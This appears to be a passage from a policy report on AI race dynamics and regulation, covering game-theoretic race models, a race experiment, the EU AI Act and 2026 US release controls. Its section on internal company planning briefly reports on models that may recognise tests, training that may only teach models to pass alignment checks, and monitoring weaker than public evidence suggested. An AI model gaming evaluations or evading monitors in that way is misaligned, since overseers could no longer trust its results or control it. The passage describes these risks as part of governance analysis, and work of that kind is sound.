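The most important contacts since then came in the autumn of 2026. On 20 September Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, met Chinese officials in New York and proposed a system for warning each other about AI incidents. The talks did not cover chip controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Lim and Kok (2026) report that experts saw room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management, where both countries are vulnerable, but expected mistrust to limit it.

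At the end of Xi's state visit that week, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the channel to a nuclear hotline. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government called them an AI dialogue. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the American name does not mean the two countries agreed to negotiate about superintelligence.

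In November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government had explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. A warning could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. But the government that sends it has to admit a failure to its main rival, so it may wait until it is sure, when the warning is less useful.

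Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States announced its new chip rule. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This covers far more than the 2024 nuclear agreement, but "involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to approving a whole operation in advance. The dispute over chips remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

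## Mathematical models of a race, and an experiment

Managers at Google and Microsoft hurried partly because they expected their rivals to, and opponents of an AI slowdown make a similar argument about China. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, can show when this reasoning holds. Most models of an AI race are solved by finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. The models cover how fast companies develop AI but not how fast customers adopt it. They also assume that going faster means taking more risk, so they cannot show whether it does.

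### Skill, safety and enmity

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Capability mostly decides who wins when µ is large, but a team can win by taking fewer precautions when µ is small.

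A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If enmity is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if it is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, enmity is 1, µ is 1.5, and neither team knows how capable either of them is. (This is plausible because a company can know its budget and staff without knowing how hard the problem is.) Both teams start with a safety level of 0.9. If one of them cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/1.5, or about 0.0067. Winning rather than losing is worth 0.9 to the team, so the higher chance of winning gains it 0.006. But the team already had an even chance of winning, and a disaster is now 0.01 more likely whenever it wins, so it loses 0.005. The cut therefore leaves the team 0.001 better off, and the other team can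 make the same calculation.

Both teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost. For *n* teams, this happens when

$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

(If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.) The two teams have a safety level of 0.75 and a 25 percent chance of disaster. Each still has an even chance of winning, as it would if both had taken every precaution.

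The probability of disaster also depends on what the teams know. With µ at 1.5, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these probabilities:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Less enmity makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. More surprisingly, information about capabilities also makes it more dangerous. When two teams have an enmity of 1 and each knows only its own capability, each chooses a safety level of half its capability. Strong teams therefore give up part of their advantage to take precautions, which brings the scores closer together. Because the scores are closer, a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by twice as much as it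 otherwise would. When the teams also know each other's capabilities, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. Two random capabilities between 0 and 1.5 differ by 0.5 on average, so the leader typically takes about half the possible precautions.

Adding teams can occasionally lower the chance of disaster. If µ is 4, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the chance falls from 4.7 percent with two teams to 4.0 percent with five. This happens because only weak teams take risks in that case, and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

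The teams in this model may lack information, but their beliefs are correct on average. The Americans who built the atomic bomb, however, knew little about the German project and overestimated it, so better information might have made them less afraid. The model's teams also choose their safety level only once, so they cannot respond when a rival slows down.

### Three labs and a shared danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the race over time, from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each decide how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. They use another 5 percent for safety research and the rest to serve customers.

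A lab that arrives early is more likely to win a commercial prize. But faster research raises the risk of losing control of AI, which would destroy the business of all three labs. Each lab gets the whole benefit of its head start but bears only a third of the losses its extra speed causes the three labs.

Gan compares this race with a rule that sets the same research share for every lab. The rule maximises the labs' combined payoff, which excludes effects on customers and anyone else a catastrophe would harm.

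| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the race (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Three labs, with a prize that does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule that allows at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Four racing labs | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

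All the figures for three racing labs are assumptions. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and sets the value of a head start so that the model reproduces that share. The other rows are calculations that depend on the same assumptions, so the table cannot show that competition makes real AI companies go almost four times as fast.

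The length of the race follows from a formula for the number of months *T* that a lab needs if it spends a share *x* of its computing power on capability research. With Gan's numbers, it is

$$2^{T/12} = 1 + \sqrt{\frac{0.5}{x}}\,\left(2^{18/12} - 1\right)$$

At *x* = 0.5 the square root is 1 and *T* is 18. If the lab halves its share to 0.25, the square root becomes 1.414. The bracket is 1.828, so the right-hand side is 1 + 1.414 × 1.828, or 3.586. This gives

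$$T = 12 \log_2 3.586 \approx 22.1$$

Halving the research share delays the lab by only about four months, partly because research has diminishing returns. Half the computing power still gives 71 percent of the speed, which alone would stretch 18 months to about 25. The lab's total computing power also doubles every six months, so a slower lab has more of it for the later stages. The common rule therefore has to stop capability research almost completely to make the race last 69 months.

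In the model, delay helps because it gives labs time to learn more about safety. A year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64 percent. If safety research achieved nothing, waiting would only expose people to dangerous systems for longer, and even the common rule would not slow the labs down. Someone who expects safety research to need experiments on more capable models therefore has good reason to doubt the 69-month figure.

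To see why racing labs don't wait, let *V* be the amount by which one more month of delay would reduce the total danger. Under the common rule, the labs accept the delay if *V* is at least 0.25 percent, the monthly rate at which they discount future profits. A racing lab accepts it only if

$$V \ge Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

*N* is the number of labs, *r* is the discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.75 percent plus 7.5 percent. A racing lab therefore wants about 33 times as much safety in return for a month's delay.

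Most of that difference comes from the prize, but the prize's share of the extra risk is harder to say. If Gan first removes the link between speed and the prize, 91 percent of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule disappears, but the prize accounts for only 39 percent of the gap if Gan first makes each lab count all the danger from its own research. The average of the two estimates is 65 percent, and it falls to 44 percent if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75.

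### One careful lab, audits and open research

If one lab in Gan's model cuts its research to 0.06 percent, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. They still finish in about 20 months, according to the arrival formula. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, a drop 27 percent as large as the one the common rule would achieve.

In Gan's model with three labs, when one lab slows down slightly, the others slow down too only if the prize is worth more than three times what a lab would have without it. If the prize is worth less, they speed up. Gan's baseline sets the prize at exactly three times that amount, so whether rivals slow down or speed up depends on a number nobody has measured.

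Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026 that covers safety controls and audits but not speed. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up. If the audits led every lab to raise the share of its computing power used for safety research from 5 to 25 percent, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent, but the labs would put all the rest into capability research. If the labs used the same share for safety and also followed a common rule, the probability would be 4 percent. The calculation leaves out any direct benefit of the audits, such as catching a dangerous model before its release.

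Open research slows the labs as much as a common rule does, if every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, so speed no longer helps any of them win the prize. Each lab's research also advances all the labs, so each has to weigh the whole danger against the whole benefit. Chinese copying of American models similarly reduces the gain from rushing out any one model.

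Real companies publish late and keep some findings private, which restores part of the race. Foreign competitors would read the published findings too. The model covers only loss of control, so it leaves out criminals who might use published methods to build dangerous systems.

### Where the calibration fails

If the race at full speed takes less than about 13 months, no value of a head start makes labs choose the 50 percent research share that Gan assumes. The same total danger is then spread over fewer months, so slowing down means spending more time in a very dangerous period, and labs have less reason to wait. If Gan keeps the original value of a head start for a 12-month race, the labs spend as much as they can on research and finish in 9.4 months.

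The calibration also fails if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent. Labs would then spend more than half their computing power on research even without a prize for speed, because they discount future profits and ignore the losses they impose on other labs. The prize would therefore not be needed to explain why they race. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent for catastrophe. Gan reasonably argues that the probability should be higher in a full-speed race than in general, but the model still fits a pessimist's view of AI better than a typical researcher's.

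### When companies stop racing

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would probably support a pause if every competitor paused too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies whether two companies in that position would stop. In its model, stopping is permanent, and the danger comes from developing AI rather than from using it.

Suppose another month of development would permanently raise a company's profits by 3 percent if its rival made no progress, but would also carry a 2 percent risk of a disaster that ended all profits. The company would continue. As AI advances, the danger grows relative to the gain, and at some point the company would rather stop if its rival stopped too. If both companies are rational, know this about each other and can see immediately when the other stops, they will stop by that point, because either can stop first knowing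 that the other will see it and follow.

If each company is slow to learn that the other has stopped, both may keep going because neither can count on a quick response. In the worst case, neither ever stops and disaster is certain. The same happens if the companies have too little trust in each other's rationality. But faster detection does not always help, because it also means a company loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first.

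Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let companies pause and start again while safety research advances at a steady speed *g*. A company can develop AI at any speed up to 1. There is no danger as long as AI stays within what safety research can handle. Once AI gets ahead of it, disaster strikes at a rate λ (which is constant in the simplest version). A company's profits grow at a rate α with its own progress and shrink at a rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on the danger:

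| Danger | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Both companies race. |
| λ between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α | They may race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects of the other. |
| λ above (1 − *g*)α | They can keep pace with safety research, and constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. |

For example, if α is 2, β is 1 and safety research moves at half the maximum speed, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. At a danger of 0.9, both companies would be better off keeping pace with safety research. But a company that expects its rival to race will race too, because if it slowed down it would lose its lead and be safe only for a while. If safety research moved at 0.9 of the maximum speed, the boundaries would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and restraint would be easier to sustain. But even when the danger is great, the leading company keeps racing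 if safety research is already very far behind, because waiting for it to catch up would take too long.

Companies can also hide their progress by delaying the release of new models. In the middle range, a longer delay lets a company that violates an understanding build a bigger lead before its rival notices. If the delay is long enough, the understanding breaks down. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could help by reporting on models before release.

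This differs from Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes races more dangerous, because the teams in their model choose only once, so knowing that a rival is close can only push them to take more risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can respond to each other, so a company can slow down without giving its rival a long secret lead. AI companies release new models every few months and watch each other closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's model fits them better.

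Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) are less hopeful in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety, and the share that goes to speed grows with the number of companies. If the market is big enough, companies race even though they expect racing to leave them worse off. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the economists work, explains that a disaster would hurt a company whether or not it had joined the race.

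Suppose, for example, that success is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the others, a disaster costs every company 100, and there is a 60 percent chance of disaster once anyone builds the AI. Even the winner can expect 40 − 60 = −20, so all the companies would be better off if nobody built it. But if four others are racing anyway, a company can expect −60 if it stays out and 0.2 × 40 − 60 = −52 if it joins with a one-in-five chance of winning. A company's leaders can therefore sincerely call for rules that bind everyone while they spend billions on the race.

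The example assumes that the other four will race whatever the fifth does. UChicago Harris also reports that if one company could convincingly commit to going slowly, its competitors should slow down too, whereas in Gan's model they may slow down only a little or even speed up. The models also have different implications for policy. When there are few companies, giving each more resources can make AI safer, because they can spend more on safety as well as speed, so limiting computing power may not reduce risk.

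These models assume that all the companies know how large the danger is. Real developers disagree about it, and a company that thinks the danger is small will race even if its rivals are willing to slow down.

### An experiment with paid players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online and paired them as rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

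If both players chose safe development in a round, each earned 1 point, and if both chose unsafe development, each earned 2. If only one chose unsafe development, that player earned 2.4 points and the other earned 0.6. The player ahead at the end won another 100 points, and tied players won 50 each. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

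Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions: that people would play more safely with a maximum risk of 90 percent than with 60 percent, and that people's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice of gambles, would predict unsafe play. But players chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time in both groups, and their choice of gamble did not predict how often they did so. The experimenters added the 10 percent group after seeing early results. Its members played unsafe more often, 64 percent of the time, but the difference was not statistically significant once the analysis accounted for other factors.

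The maximum risk may have mattered so little because, in every group, a little unsafe play against a safe rival greatly raised a player's expected score. In a nine-round game, two players who always played safe would tie and earn 59 points each. If one made a single unsafe move, that player would win with 110.4 points if no setback occurred. Even with a maximum risk of 90 percent, one unsafe move in nine carries only a 10 percent chance of a setback, so the player could expect about 99 points.

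After the predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. In the clearest pattern, people tended to play unsafe after their rival had done so. In one regression, a rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice by about 2.4. At those odds, a player who would otherwise choose unsafe development half the time would choose it about 70 percent of the time. Another analysis allowed for some pairs being more prone to unsafe play than others, and its estimate was less than half as large. If there were no real link, chance would produce an estimate at least as large as the second estimate about 6 percent of the time.

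The evidence that falling behind leads players to choose unsafe development is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, those further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe development, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. Among players who had just played unsafe, the estimated chance of doing so again was slightly higher for those further ahead.

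The rules also gave players who were behind a good reason to play unsafe. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, so one who was sure to lose could earn more in every round by playing unsafe and risk nothing. This is partly realistic, as Google's early caution about chatbots suggests. But if a struggling AI company released a dangerous system, it could harm people outside the company, and the game did not include them.

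The finding about rivals' moves agrees with Google's reaction to ChatGPT, but the game adds little to that direct evidence. The main prize was worth £2, and a player's total bonus could not exceed £5. Players saw each other's moves and position after every round, whereas AI companies can hide their best models for months. The players also had no customers, safety staff or regulators to answer to.

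A larger problem is that every player had a rival. The experiment varied the risk but not the competition, so it cannot show how much of the unsafe play came from competition and how much from the higher pay for unsafe moves. To separate them, the experimenters would need another group that played for similar rewards without an opponent.

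## How fast rules for AI have been written

The last part of the argument about AI's speed is that institutions cannot keep up. Governments have so far acted very slowly in some cases and very quickly in others. The European Union (EU) published its draft AI Act nineteen months before ChatGPT came out, yet some of the Act's rules will not apply until August 2028. The United States has no comparable law, but in June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models ten days after President Trump ordered a voluntary system of review.

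### Two explanations for late rules

The Collingridge dilemma is that a technology's harms become clear only once the technology is hard to change. It comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British researcher on technology policy. Early in the twentieth century, for example, a British royal commission on the motor car thought the worst problem was dust from untarred roads. Collingridge wrote that by the time people understand the real harms, "control has become costly and slow", because homes, jobs and other technologies depend on the technology as it is.

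Collingridge recommended responding to this problem with choices that people could correct later, since he did not expect better forecasting to solve it. That meant keeping alternatives available and preferring technologies that are easy to change. American utilities did the opposite in the 1960s when they ordered dozens of large reactors before any had run.

Legal scholars have a different explanation, the "pacing problem". In *The Laws of Disruption* (2009), Larry Downes argued that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change in small steps. Gary Marchant developed the idea in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), arguing that legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to adapt, and that many laws assume technology will stay as it is. An American law from 1986, for instance, let investigators read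 emails older than 180 days without a judge's warrant, because storage was so expensive then that a message left on a server for six months seemed abandoned.

A parliament that legislated twice as fast would reduce the pacing problem, but it might do worse on Collingridge's dilemma because it would be regulating harms nobody had seen yet.

### The EU's AI Act

The table sets the Act's main dates beside well-known models from around the same time.

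| Date | AI Act | Models |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act. | GPT-3 (2020) |
| December 2022 | Member states agree on their position. | ChatGPT (30 November) |
| June 2023 | The European Parliament agrees on its position. | GPT-4 (March) |
| December 2023 | Negotiators reach a deal. | Gemini (December) |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force. | GPT-4o (May), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) |
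| February 2025 | The first bans apply. | Deep Research, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February) |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply. | GPT-5 (August) |
| August 2026 | Most other rules apply, and enforcement widens. | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 (early summer) |
| December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses apply. | |
| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products apply. | |

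The Commission's proposal sorted AI systems by their use, with strict rules for risky uses such as marking exams or choosing job applicants. This suited software with one job, but a general-purpose model can mark an exam, write a poem or help a hacker, so it has no single use to classify. Governments had drafted some provisions on general-purpose AI before ChatGPT, but negotiators developed the Act's chapter on these models in 2023. The chapter's duties began to apply 32 months after ChatGPT's release, and the Commission could fine developers for breaking them only after 44 months.

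Even the new chapter contains a number that will age. A model counts as posing "systemic risk", and its developer has extra duties, if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In 2024 Epoch AI's researchers estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that continued, a model as capable as one at the threshold in August 2024 would need, *m* months later,

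$$C(m) = 10^{25} \times 2^{-m/8}$$

operations. After two years this is an eighth of the original figure, so a developer could build an equally capable model without reaching the threshold. The largest new models still exceed it easily. The Commission can also change the threshold or add individual models to the list without a new law, so the legislators had partly foreseen the problem.

As of December 2026, the EU's AI Act requires all developers of general-purpose models to document them, summarise their training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, lists nine banned practices. Eight of the bans, including those on social scoring and on emotion recognition at work, have applied since February 2025. The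 ninth, on AI that makes child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, took effect in December 2026.

The EU's rules for high-risk uses of AI were due to take effect in August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them by sixteen months, and the rules for AI inside regulated products by a year. Member states gave final approval on 29 June, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law firm Cooley reports that the amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

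Missing technical standards were one of the main reasons for the delay. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it is obeying the law. Without one, it has to guess what a phrase such as "appropriate accuracy" requires. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write the standards in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. The Commission has not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models and instead points developers to a code of practice.

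The speed of frontier AI explains little of this delay, because many high-risk systems, such as those for scoring loan applicants, use statistical methods that are decades old. Marchant's point about slow institutions explains it better. Although the technology changed an unusual amount during the legislative process, the Act was not slow by EU standards. It took a little over three years from proposal to publication, compared with more than four for the EU's general data protection law.

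### Controls on releases in the United States

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the model's hacking abilities prompted work on an executive order. According to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, but the White House cancelled the ceremony after technology executives objected and some of the president's advisers had doubts. A leaked draft would have given the government access to powerful models 90 days before release. The order Trump signed on 2 June reduced this to 30 days.

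Executive Order 14409 called for a "voluntary framework" covering models selected through a classified test of their cyber abilities. It stated that nothing in the relevant section authorised "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as mainly concerned with cybersecurity and critical infrastructure.

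| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the order. |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department applies export controls to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic withdraws them. |
| 26 June | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores its models. |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the administration has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. |
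| Early August | Officials reportedly finish the framework but do not publish it. |

Fable 5 was the publicly available version of Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal institute, calls the government's action a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew it from Americans too, presumably because the company couldn't easily check every user's nationality.

Export law was poorly suited to this. It treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. But according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, a model's future answers do not exist yet, and the Commerce Department's export agency has said potential access is not a release. The department might instead have put the models on its list of controlled items. The Biden administration had planned a category for the trained parameters of AI models, but in May 2025 the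 Trump administration cancelled the rule that would have created it.

*Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, from the AI news outlet Transformer, calls the government's decision "entirely arbitrary". A report from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, apparently prompted it. The government had not announced a threshold for danger or a formal test that the models had failed. Customers lost a product they were already using, and they couldn't tell whether the government was worried about safety or wanted to punish Anthropic, because the company had been in a legal fight with the Defense Department since February.

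Speed alone did not cause these problems. In 1955 the Surgeon General asked Cutter to recall its polio vaccine a day or two after the first reports of illness, and in 2023 California suspended Cruise's self-driving permits within weeks of an accident. In each case officials already had recognised powers over the product and evidence that someone had been hurt. Rules that take years to write can therefore make later decisions quick and predictable. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that some people in the industry had begun to miss Biden-style regulation.

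The episode also complicates Collingridge's claim that late control is slow. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 because the model ran on computers the company controlled. Nobody could have recalled an open-weight model once people had downloaded it. A hosted model remains technically easy to switch off, but doing so becomes more disruptive as more customers depend on it every month.

### The dispute over licensing

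Under a licensing system, a company may not sell a product until the government approves it, as with medicines. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the United States now has such a system for AI in all but name. He says the administration decides which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks before, so it had good reason to agree when officials asked it to limit GPT-5.6. Altman called the request "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch.

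An analysis of the order on Just Security, a legal website, reaches a different conclusion about the law. It argues that the order creates no licensing system, and that the administration could not lawfully create one without an existing statute or a new one from Congress. Courts would quickly stop any attempt. But a court can rule only if somebody sues, and a company that expects approval in twelve days may prefer to wait. Both accounts can therefore be right, because a company can have a strong practical reason to ask permission without a legal duty to do so. The evidence for a lasting system is still largely two cases from one summer.

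Some supporters of regulation saw more promise in the order. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that a workable mandatory system would need a government test for dangerous abilities. The test will be hard to design, and an expert at the Council on Foreign Relations calls defining a "covered frontier model" the order's most difficult task.

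Secrecy makes it harder to judge how the system works. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published on Lawfare, lists what outsiders still did not know in October, including which models the framework covers and whether participating companies may share models with foreign governments. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing for information about the framework. An article in Tech Policy Press says some tests should stay secret, since a developer could otherwise train a model to pass them. But it suggests publishing a simple measure of computing power or capability, so that developers at least know whether officials will review their model.

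The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes any compulsory check of AI models before release. It notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have let a government centre test their models voluntarily since 2024, and warns that every later administration could use a compulsory check as a political weapon. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) argues that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals. Delays of nineteen and twelve days are small compared with an American lead of about seven months. The greater harm may be that foreign customers become reluctant to depend on a product that Washington can remove overnight.

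### When to write the law

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that AI advances much faster than governments act. He writes that AI could hardly program four years earlier but now does most of the programming at the big AI companies, while Congress can take several years to pass a law. He worries that governments' recent actions are "at least a year out of step" with AI, though that figure is his judgement rather than a measurement.

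Amodei also gives reasons for waiting. In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or escape human control, but it did not know what form the dangers would take or how to test for them. A detailed law could have forced companies to do useless paperwork while missing the worst risks. He says this happened with Anthropic's own safety policy, where requirements that turn out to matter little can take up 95 percent of the effort. A company can rewrite its policy in a few weeks, but a bad law may stay in place for years.

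Anthropic supported laws that made companies disclose their safety procedures, tests and serious incidents. This is a sensible response to Collingridge's dilemma, because disclosure produces evidence about harm while the technology is still easy to change. Such laws can pass quickly. California passed SB 53 less than nine months after a senator introduced it in January 2025. But a year earlier the governor had vetoed a stricter bill, about which Amodei had mixed feelings, so disagreement can delay rules as much as slow procedures do.

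Amodei now thinks the dangers are clear enough for binding rules like those for aircraft. Independent testers would examine the largest models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research. The government could block a release that posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas, with safeguards against favouritism. Amodei's support is more credible in one way because his own company would have to obey these rules, but a large company can also afford compliance costs that might keep smaller rivals out.

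Critics of early legislation can point to the EU. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus gave the EU more time without fixing this. Critics can also cite the Act's original design, since the Commission wrote it before most people had used a chatbot and legislators then had to add a chapter on general-purpose models. Yet the EU had a law to amend when those models became important, whereas the American government had to improvise with export controls.

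Slow institutions can also delay benefits. Amodei expects AI to produce far more candidate drugs than regulators can handle, and he wants the FDA to decide now what evidence it would need to accept computer simulations in place of some experiments. In medicine, unlike in AI itself, he worries more that regulators will delay progress than that they will miss dangers.

### Planning inside a company

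AI companies know more than governments about their unreleased models and can change their plans without passing a law. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses dangers from the company's models, including misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The limitations it lists include the possibility that dangerous abilities will appear suddenly as models grow, and the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

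*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, compares the report with Anthropic's previous one. Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in a classifier, an automatic filter meant to block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. So a company close to the technology can still be slow to notice its own mistakes.

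Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk in July had indeed been low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples in the unpublished version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

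A finding that a model is safe because it is weak holds only until the next big improvement. METR published this review on 20 October, about fourteen weeks after the mid-July date that Anthropic's assessment covered. At OpenAI's 2025 pace of one language model every seven weeks, a developer could release two more models in that time.

The review was also limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it did neither. METR had much more access for a second assessment, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from AI speeding up AI research had been low in July. But it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, and a plan to act at a threshold gives little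 protection if nobody can tell when a model has reached it.

More outside reviewers alone would not solve this. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape control. Companies report good results on tests of a model's aims, but their training may only have taught the model to pass. The FDA can hold every drug company to similar standards because researchers broadly agree on how to run a trial. If a law required an "adequate" assessment of misalignment today, regulators would argue about what "adequate" means, as they have for simpler systems because the EU's standards are missing.

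### The call for an international framework

The number of leaders who mentioned concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly's annual gathering rose from three in 2017 to 135 in 2026, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). On 23 November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, closed a summit in Barbados by urging governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that the framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent oversight of advanced models and help for countries that lack expertise. Guterres said governments too often "are playing catch-up".

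Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that the UN chief told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held their makers to account. The strictest American drug laws came only after sulfanilamide and thalidomide had killed or injured people, and each was a national law that one legislature could pass.

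Small countries have an additional problem, because they use models they cannot regulate at the source. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that buyers should be able to cut off a model in an emergency, as a condition of the sale. In June, foreign users had discovered that the American government could cut off Fable 5 without consulting them.

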